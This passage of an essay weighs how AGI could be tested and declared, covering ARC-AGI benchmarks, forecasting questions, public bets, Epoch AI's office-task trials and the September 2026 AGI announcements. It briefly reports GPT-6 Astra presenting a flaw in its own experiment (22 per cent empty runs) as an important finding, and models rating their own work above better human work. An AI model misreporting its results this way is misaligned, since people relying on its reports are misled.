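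A poster on DeepLearning.AI's forum, *The Batch*, doubts that a judge can design anything truly new. Even an invented call centre relies on familiar software and ordinary workflows, so a model might succeed by recombining patterns from its training data. But professionals also rely on what they already know when they start a new job. If a system can combine familiar parts into unfamiliar work as well as professionals do, it has the ability that Ng wants to measure. The poster accepts that this ability would be very valuable, but doubts that it would prove humanlike learning.

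Ng mentions a competition only as a possibility, and no results seem to have appeared. He wouldn't be disappointed if every system failed. He thinks loose claims about AGI mislead students choosing a subject and executives planning investments, and that a public failure would help correct those claims.

### A new set of secret tasks every year

In *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, posted on LessWrong, the forecasting platform Metaculus said it was "strongly considering" a yearly test of the most general AI systems available. The organisers would change the tasks every year and not reveal them to developers in advance. Metaculus gave the same basic reason as Ng, that developers can optimise for a test they have seen. It wanted to measure what the AI researcher François Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have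 met before.

The date would matter for forecasting because people could bet their reputations on the next event's results and find out within a year whether they were right. Metaculus also wanted a numerical measure of generality instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and it wanted the measure to be sensitive enough to distinguish between systems that were still far from AGI. People would choose the tasks, but there might be no judge in Turing's sense.

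One commenter pointed out that this could leave out many convincing tests of general ability, because they are messy real-world tasks that are hard to turn into a benchmark. An example is driving a car and reacting correctly to a road sign one has never seen. The commenter suggested scoring the separate steps, but expected that to be a lot of work for the organisers and the developers. Human judging would be simpler here, since a passenger can easily tell whether the driver obeyed the sign, but it would bring back the disagreements that a numerical score is supposed to avoid.

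Keeping the tasks secret is also difficult, because companies usually run their models on their own computers and the organisers have to send them the tasks. Another commenter wondered whether companies might agree not to record the tests. If they don't, each task is secret only until its first use. Replacing the tasks every year limits the damage, but the organisers then have to invent and check a whole new set each time.

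AI researchers already replace their tests, but less systematically. Hernández-Orallo, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, describes a cycle of "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which a machine matches people on a benchmark and researchers rush to build a harder one. Metaculus would have replaced the tasks on a schedule, whether or not a machine had beaten them. Metaculus was still asking for ideas when it described the event, and does not appear to have held it.

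If it did, the results from different years would be hard to compare. An average score that rose from 40 to 60 might mean that the systems had improved or that the new tasks were easier. The organisers could check by giving this year's tasks to last year's systems, but those may no longer be available. Jones and Bergen had to use GPT-5 in their 15-minute games because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Human scores would be a more dependable baseline, provided the organisers recruited a similar group of people each year and tested them on the new tasks before the answers became public.

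## Searches for tasks that people can do and machines cannot

No one appears to have put a real system through Legg's challenge stage. Researchers come closest when they build benchmarks by looking for tasks that people find easy and leading AI systems fail. Developers then work on those tasks, and their results show how long each gap lasted. The ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019, provides an unusually long record of such results. ARC Prize, a foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

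### Puzzles with coloured grids

A task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill any hole in a green shape with yellow.

According to the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet wanted a test that a system couldn't pass by memorising. Every task has its own rule and comes with only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks require no language and only very basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

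The first version had little human testing. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private evaluation tasks, scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together solved every task. This shows that people can do the tasks, but a sample of two is too small to show how well people typically do.

Machines did badly at these tasks for a long time. In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. Language models improved enormously at other things in those years, but making them bigger helped little here. Letting a system adapt during the test did help, and one contest entry that did this reached 53.5 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer,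 made further progress from late that year.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new benchmark kept the grids but used rules with several steps, so a task took people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people tested the tasks. Between two and ten of them attempted each task, and at least two had to solve it.

The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent. ARC Prize reported that by December of that year the top commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 per cent at $30 a task. Six months later Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Contest teams, who have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, caught up within another six months. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four of them passed 85 per cent on the private tasks in the December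 2026 results, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 per cent.

Some of this progress may have come from practice with the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that Gemini's training data contained plenty of ARC material.

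It also says that leading models have probably trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers meant to target the test. A model can invent a puzzle, try to solve it, check the answer by computer and learn from the successful attempts, and a developer can repeat this millions of times. Keeping the test items private doesn't prevent such training from helping if they closely resemble the public ones.

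### Games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so a player might have to discover that one key rotates a bar, then that the bar opens a path, and finally that the aim is to get a block to the other side.

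ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games. To check that two games differed, its staff tested whether a single program less than half the combined length of two separate solutions could solve both. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the grids.

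If fewer than two of the ten people who tried a game completed every level, the developers watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised the game. Many games had six or more successful players, so at least those seem to be tasks that people can typically do.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. For each level,

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

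A system that needs 100 actions to finish a level where the baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. A system that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus, but this can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so a system that matches people on the first three levels but can't finish the fourth scores 40 per cent.

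At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, the best result among the four leading models that ARC Prize tested. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. With a software harness that researchers had developed on three of the public games, Opus 4.6 rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another.

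### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Less than six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark. ARC Prize tested the model at six reasoning-effort settings, in both the standard harness and the one that preserves hidden reasoning, which it calls the provider adapter. The table shows each run's score and its cost to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
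|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal in the standard harness, where Astra surprisingly did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking becomes hidden, and the harness discards it. If so, many of the failures in the standard harness happened because the model no longer had its earlier reasoning.

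A score of 62.7 per cent could mean that Astra finished everything but took about 26 per cent more actions than people, or that it played efficiently but left much unfinished. The second seems more likely, because ARC Prize reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game. Before the launch, ARC Prize had instead thought that machines might solve the games but would need many more actions than people.

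In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. (This was the run that scored 98.6 per cent, not the one that scored 99.9.)

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the score counts only actions and participants had no financial reason to save them. They got $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than working out what it does. Astra had no time limit for thinking before each action.

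If the test set still had the 55 games it had at launch, the 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game. A human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra met that standard when efficiency was measured by the number of actions, but not when it was measured by cost.

Astra's notes suggest that it was working out the rules rather than guessing. It invented a shorthand for the games and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and what to do next. One plan listed, in order, which mechanisms to extend or shorten and to what length.

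Later models have done about as well. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November, and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to do this, and got only 70.3 per cent in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in that harness, 81.2 per cent, Faisal reports. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and by that stricter test machines had not fully closed the gap with people in December. People disagree about whether failing in the standard harness should count against a system.

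### When nobody can make another test

ARC Prize warned at the launch, long before Astra, that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI. Unlike the games, much of life has no fixed rules or definite way to win. A person who takes over a struggling school, for example, has to decide what success would be, and the pupils don't always respond in the same way.

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary at the launch, the foundation similarly holds that the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test.

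Chollet's criterion is close to Legg's second stage, since both men would accept AGI after a search fails to find tasks that people can do and machines cannot. But Legg's challengers examine one system for a few months, while Chollet's criterion applies to the whole field and has no deadline, so someone would have to decide how long the search must go on without success. ARC Prize is still working on the fourth version of its test, so the current lack of a new one doesn't show that it can no longer find such tasks.

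The criterion could also be met too early, because designers might run out of benchmarks while challengers were still finding failures. A challenger needs only one task that the system fails, but a benchmark needs many tasks of the same kind, preferably ones that a computer can mark. The imaginary Osprey's failure at the card game would disqualify it under Legg's rule, but nobody would build a benchmark around the game if every other system could learn it.

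In another respect, the foundation asks for more than Legg does. Its requirement of "any skill a human can" acquire includes skills few people ever acquire, such as composing a great symphony. That seems closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI.

The successor, ARC-AGI-4, may move further in that direction. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. If the tasks are like finding a new use for a broken umbrella, which most people can do, ordinary adults will pass and the test will suit Legg's second stage. If they are like inventing a better umbrella, which few people can do, a system could fail every one and still be a minimal AGI.

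### Questions that models got wrong

Another way to find gaps is to collect questions and keep those that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam invited specialists to submit questions, tried each one on several leading models, and rejected those the models could answer. Other specialists then reviewed the rest.

Asking specialists for questions that defeat a model is a good way to find hard questions, but specialists will tend to choose obscure topics. One question in the exam is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, which hardly anyone knows. The exam's makers checked that models failed and that experts approved of the answers, but they didn't require that ordinary people succeed. A system could therefore get every question wrong and still be able to do everything that people typically can.

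Keeping only the questions a model fails also selects some that it failed by chance. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly every time it is asked. A single round of filtering would keep about 200 questions, and the model would get about 160 of them right on a second try. Challengers who try thousands of tasks on a system will also find some chance failures, so they need to repeat each failed task before they take it to the arbiter.

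### Work that employees would have to redo

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, looked for tasks that machines cannot do by giving six models work that its own staff do and grading the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

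On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem if they are expected to check their own work.

In an earlier round in October, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work by the share it met of the requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65 per cent, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and the unmet requirements may be the hardest part.

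In one of its failures, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

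These are professional tasks, and most adults couldn't plan the experiment. The results therefore count against the claim that AI can replace Epoch's staff, but not directly against a claim of minimal AGI. It would also help to know how often an employee's first draft scores 100 per cent.

They could still give a challenger ideas. Outside research, people also mistake faults in their own set-up for discoveries. For example, someone might leave the oven too cool and conclude that the recipe is bad. A challenger could devise a dozen everyday tasks with a hidden fault of this kind and try them on the system and on fifty adults. If most of the adults noticed the fault and the system didn't, she would have an admissible failure. But most of the adults might miss it too.

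### How long the gaps lasted

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 15 months before a leading model scored close to 90 per cent, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months, if results using the adapter are counted. Smaller systems have followed quickly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game's rules and saves the confirmed ones in files. Frieder credits the result to many separate improvements, none of them decisive.

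New tasks that people can do and machines cannot took longer to find and develop. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, eight months before the full version, so the benchmark took longer to prepare than to beat. The next benchmark is due at least four months after Astra's result. Challengers could work faster because they wouldn't need 135 polished games, but two months looks short by comparison.

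ARC Prize found a new gap between people and models each time it released a new version of its benchmark. We can't infer from this how often such searches succeed, because nobody releases a benchmark that models already pass, and designers may have tried and dropped many other ideas. If designers recorded the ideas they tried, we could estimate much better how often a search finds a gap, and therefore how strong the evidence is when a search finds none.

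The scores on ARC Prize's list also show how far success on one version carried over to the next.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
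| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Every model on the list that scored more than 30 per cent on the games scored at least 83 per cent on the harder grids, but many models did well on the grids and failed at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored almost the same on the first two versions but differ by 70 points on the third. The harness may explain part of such differences. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score on the games by changing two harness settings, but even a tripled score would have been about 23 per cent, far below the model's 92.5 per cent on the grids.

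Success at the games also did not carry over reliably to Epoch's office. GPT-6.2 Astra had the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but Fable 5.2 did much better work in the office. Scores from the standard harness put the two models in the same order as Epoch's results do. This might be because keeping good notes matters in both settings, or it might be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only two models.

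## Deciding which additional tasks count

A challenger who finds a task that a system fails still has to persuade others that the task is fair. People who bet on AI progress have a similar problem, because they must specify tasks and pass marks that both sides will still accept years later. Their bets are a good guide to the disputes that Legg's second stage would cause.

### Eight tasks out of ten

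In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

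They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't label the tasks, but the order suggests this grouping:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
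- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- The most proficient people: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

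A system that could do everything in the first two groups would score only six, so Brundage can't win without at least two feats that hardly any human could manage. Several readers objected to this. The list might suit full AGI, but Legg's challengers could use less than half of it to test a candidate for minimal AGI. Even the first group is harder than it looks, because an amendment requires obituaries as good as those in the New York Times.

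In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The judges will instead have to decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can meet that condition even if nobody has tried it.

The mathematical evidence has also changed since Marcus wrote. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. A system that can help with that can probably also convert many existing proofs. But the bet's terms now suggest testing 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all of them. A system that converts 97 per cent of papers correctly would have only a 54 per cent chance of passing. The discovery task is more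 debatable, because the judges would have to decide whether proving a famous conjecture shifts a paradigm, and whether people had "little or no" involvement when human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Readers found other problems with the wording. One pointed out that Marcus and Brundage set no general rule for how often a system must repeat a success, so a single fluke might count. The coding task includes the word "reliably", but the legal task doesn't. If half of a system's briefs cited an invented case, ten attempts would still produce at least one brief without one 99.9 per cent of the time. Another reader noted that 10,000 lines of code could be an operating-system kernel or a routine website.

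### An exam, a model car and a long conversation

In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict a date, using more specific conditions than the bet. A single "unified" system has to meet four requirements, each of which at least some people can meet.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Could a typical adult pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass for human with judges who ask hard questions | Two hours of text, images and audio | Yes |
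| Build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions | One satisfactory car | Probably, with patience |
| Answer questions in many academic and professional subjects | 90% on average | No |
| Solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews | 90% at the first attempt | No |

The third requirement uses MMLU, one of the benchmarks that Patel suggested to Legg, but MMLU is no longer difficult for models. In a comparison published in October, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists a score of 90.5 per cent for Gemma 4, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

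The requirement has also become easier to meet. The prediction site Manifold has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with an older wording that also requires at least 75 per cent in every subject. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026 requires only the average. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. A system that guessed at random in five subjects and scored 97 per cent in the others would fail under the older wording but pass under the newer one.

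The programming requirement has also aged because its benchmark, APPS, has become harder to run. According to the documentation for one version, *APPS*, newer releases of the software library that version uses can't load the problems. A tester can install an old release, but a certificate that had to last for years would need someone to maintain its tests.

The conversation and car tasks each require only one demonstration, although the conversation requirement also includes the word "reliably". One success is a sensible standard for a forecasting question about when something first becomes possible, but a poor one for a certificate, which also has to cover reliability.

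The exam requirements are too hard for a typical person, but some people think the four requirements together are too easy for a machine. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small group of traders put the chance that they are too easy at 76 per cent. The market's creator worries that a model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might still qualify. Both complaints can be right, as they were about the million-dollar test that Fry put to Legg.

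Forecasters had expected a system to meet the criteria in October 2033, according to an autumn 2025 version of Barnett's page. Metaculus later gave a median of November 2030. Most of this change probably reflects progress in AI, since the long conversation and the car look like the harder requirements. But anyone comparing forecasts over several years needs to check that the wording has stayed the same.

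### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a robot could enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. A challenger might want to use this task because most adults can do it, but Legg's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

The argument for excluding coffee-making is that intelligence doesn't require a body. A person paralysed from the neck down can't make coffee but still has general intelligence. A robot might also drop the cup because its gripper is worn. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks partly so that their bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

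Much of the work of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is cognitive. You have to guess which cupboard holds the cups, work out how to use the machine and notice that it has no water. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) observes that if testers drop the requirement for a body, only digital knowledge work remains. A system could do that work very well and still understand very little about kitchens.

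A recent experiment suggests that when an AI system fails at a robot task, the model can be more responsible than the hardware. Import AI (2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether its models could get a four-legged robot to carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do them at all, and people using it took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes. If a challenger had used these tasks in 2025, the developer might have blamed the hardware, even though the model was mostly responsible.

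An arbiter could separate the two causes by asking people to operate the same robot remotely, with the same cameras and controls. If they can make the coffee and the system can't, the robot's hardware isn't the cause. The system might still lack only fine motor control, which is arguably not cognitive. To rule this out, the arbiter could let the system direct a human helper who does exactly what it says. If the system still can't get the coffee made, it has failed a cognitive task.

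### Faulty set-ups and trick questions

Developers will also want to exclude failures that a better harness would have prevented, and they can cite GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 as a good precedent. A challenger can reply that customers get the system as it is sold, and that people can learn a game without an engineer reorganising their memories first.

Tests vary widely in how much human help they allow the AI. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member spent 30 to 60 minutes per task trying to get AIs to do it, and acknowledged that more effort could have improved the results a lot. The bet allows about ten person-weeks per task, so a model that failed under Epoch's conditions could succeed under the bet's.

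Certifying the model and the harness together would probably be fairest. The developer would choose the harness before the search began, and any later failure would count unless the testers' own equipment had caused it. The developer would then have a strong incentive to choose a good harness, and customers would know exactly what had passed.

Failures caused by the format of a task are harder to judge. In *A2RBench* (2026), researchers gave models puzzles made of symbols and then replaced the symbols, for example by writing "a" for "0". The accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 36.5 to 20.2 per cent, but hardly changed when the researchers varied the puzzles in other ways. The underlying rule is the same in both versions, so the drop looks like a real weakness if people do equally well on both. But people would also struggle with long division if the digits were letters,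 so a challenger should test people on the new format before blaming the system.

She should do the same with trick questions. One reader of the bet proposed asking about a film that doesn't exist, to see whether the system admits it has never heard of it. ChatGPT passed this test when a reader asked it about "Infinite Garanimals". The question is fair if most people would say they don't know the film, though a developer may call it a trap. People often have to deal with false assumptions, such as when a tourist asks for a bus that stopped running years ago.

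Other trick questions fool people too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's. A system shouldn't fail for giving the same answer.

Some questions have no agreed answer. When one reader mentioned films that even repeat viewers disagree about, Marcus replied that a great answer would be that it is hard to say, with some considerations on each side. That seems right, and an arbiter should reject a challenge that requires a single answer to a question on which people are divided.

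### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, proposed a much harder test in February 2026. An AI would receive only the scientific knowledge available before 1901. To pass, it would have to produce the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), Hassabis thinks AGI requires the full cognitive range of the human brain, above all original thought, and that high scores on standard benchmarks show only improvement at narrow tasks.

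The cut-off date is a good idea because it prevents a system from passing by repeating what it has read. Hawkins recommends the same precaution, which he calls out-of-time testing. In his example, developers train a system only on material from before the Bitcoin white paper and then ask it for equivalent work. He chose that paper because it required no experiments. Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect, by contrast, used measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, so the cut-off would deny the AI some of the evidence Einstein had.

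The test also wouldn't work on the system a developer submitted, because today's leading models have all been trained on text about relativity. The developer would have to train another model on the far smaller amount of text that survives from before 1901. If that model failed, the shortage of text might be the reason.

A test for minimal AGI should not require revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, because almost nobody could pass it. Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes a proposal by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks to judge general intelligence by increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. They put such breakthroughs in a superhuman tier that few people reach. A challenger who wants to test originality could instead ask for something most adults can do, such as making up a game for three bored children.

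The Einstein test is better suited to full AGI. In October 2026, Hassabis predicted that AGI would arrive within two to three years. If he meant AGI by this standard, he was forecasting a different event from Legg's minimal AGI.

### New tasks and moved goalposts

When a system passes a test and its critics produce another, its developers often complain that the critics have moved the goalposts. This complaint has some history behind it. Hawkins notes that several authors have observed that people constantly change which tasks are supposed to require intelligence.

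Legg's second stage exists so that challengers can try new tasks, and a challenger who finds one that the system fails has refuted the original claim without changing it. She changes the claim only if the wording that both sides accepted before they saw the results would have excluded her task. Under that rule, a challenger may test Osprey on a new card game but may not demand a great symphony.

Developers and organisers can also make a standard easier. Metaculus's question became easier when it lost the 75 per cent floor. Marcus and Brundage made their proof task easier by limiting it to papers that rely on mathematics already available in computer-checkable form. This was reasonable because an arbitrary paper might depend on hundreds of pages that nobody had converted, but anyone who reports the result should mention the change.

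The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about the structure of that task, has conceded a bet of his own, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, published in August 2026. In March 2025, he mocked exaggerated AI predictions on social media, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. He could have objected that such papers don't require real understanding, but the bet was only about whether AI could write one.

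Setting two pass marks in advance can also help. *Hurtling through 2026* does this for a set of predictions about AI. One high mark requires a system to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired existing game. When the author checked, models hadn't reached that mark but could probably, in the author's view, reach the low one with a good harness. With two marks, a critic can admit real progress without accepting that the harder task is done.

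### Four rules and a card game

No one seems to have published a full set of rules for Legg's challenge stage. The four rules below combine lessons from these bets and tests, and the numbers that follow are only examples.

1. Agree on what makes a task admissible before the search begins.
2. Show that a stated share of people can do the task.
3. Count a failure only if the system also fails on variants of the task.
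4. Reopen the search after any repair.

In Osprey's case, the developer, the challengers and the arbiter might agree that a task can last up to eight days, can't depend on private information, and must be one that at least two-thirds of adults can do. They shouldn't list specific tasks, since that would turn the search into another fixed battery.

A challenger invents a card game, teaches it to Osprey on a Monday, lets it practise every day, and tests it the following Monday against a simple computer opponent she has written. Beginners beat this opponent in about 5 hands out of 20. She sets the pass mark at 10, which a player who had learned nothing would reach only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Osprey wins 4 hands and fails. In the earlier version of this example, the arbiter counted how many adults played better by the end of the week, which was too generous because luck alone would make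 about half of all players seem to improve.

Fifty adults then spend a week on the game, and 43 of them pass. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all adults who could pass starts at about 74 per cent, so the game is admissible. If she had tested only 12 adults and 10 had passed, the interval would start at about 55 per cent, and she would need to recruit more.

A drawback of this rule is that Osprey could be very bad at many tasks that 60 per cent of adults can do, and no challenger could use any of them. Lowering the required share to half would admit those tasks, but most adults would also fail many of them.

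Osprey might also have been unlucky, since seven of the fifty adults failed too. An AI system's results can vary a lot from run to run. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that on one set of competition mathematics problems, a model's average score over 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so for a single run it would be about 7 points.

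The challenger therefore invents five variants of the game, with different rules and scoring, and tries them on people to check that they are no harder than the original. Five fresh copies of Osprey learn one variant each, so this takes another week. The failure counts if Osprey fails at least four of the five. If Osprey were as good as the adults and passed each game 86 per cent of the time, it would fail at least four by chance about once in 600 cases. If it could pass each game only 10 per cent of the time, it would fail at least four in 92 per cent of cases.

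Osprey might instead fail the original game every time and pass all the variants. Legg's strict rule would still disqualify it, but testers could reasonably record such a narrow failure and continue the search.

Suppose Osprey fails all five. The arbiter checks whether Osprey kept its notes overnight. If the testers' equipment deleted them, the results don't count, but if the developer's harness did, the failure stands, because the developer chose the harness. A weakness like Osprey's is plausible in a real system. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that AI struggled with it.

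After the developer repairs Osprey, the six games can join the fixed battery to check whether later versions can still play them. The challengers will need fresh tasks, such as learning an invented shorthand over a week. The developer may complain that the challengers will always get another chance. It would be fair to give the new search the same length and admission rules as the original.

Testers should retire a task when its answers become public, when its human results are out of date, or when the software no longer runs. They should then replace it with another test of the same ability. If they retired the card games without replacing them, a system that couldn't learn from practice might pass the next battery.

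## Who decides that AGI has been reached

Rules for admitting tasks are of little use without an arbiter whose rulings people accept. AGI has no such arbiter, so anyone can announce that it has been reached, as two of the industry's most prominent executives did in September 2026.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

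Brockman was no more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had already said so in March, using a modest standard that an AI agent would meet by creating a billion-dollar app that briefly goes viral and then fades. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. According to TechSpot (2026), he also told investors on an earnings call that the milestone was senseless.

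Both men had a commercial interest in their claims. Huang pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That interest is a reason to check the claims, but as the AGI Society noted a few days later, neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Forrester reports that Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

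Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI. He said it was unclear whether Astra met even OpenAI's own standard of doing most economically valuable cognitive work, and he thought it did not, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Legg works for a competitor, so he also has a stake in the question, but he did name the standard he was using.

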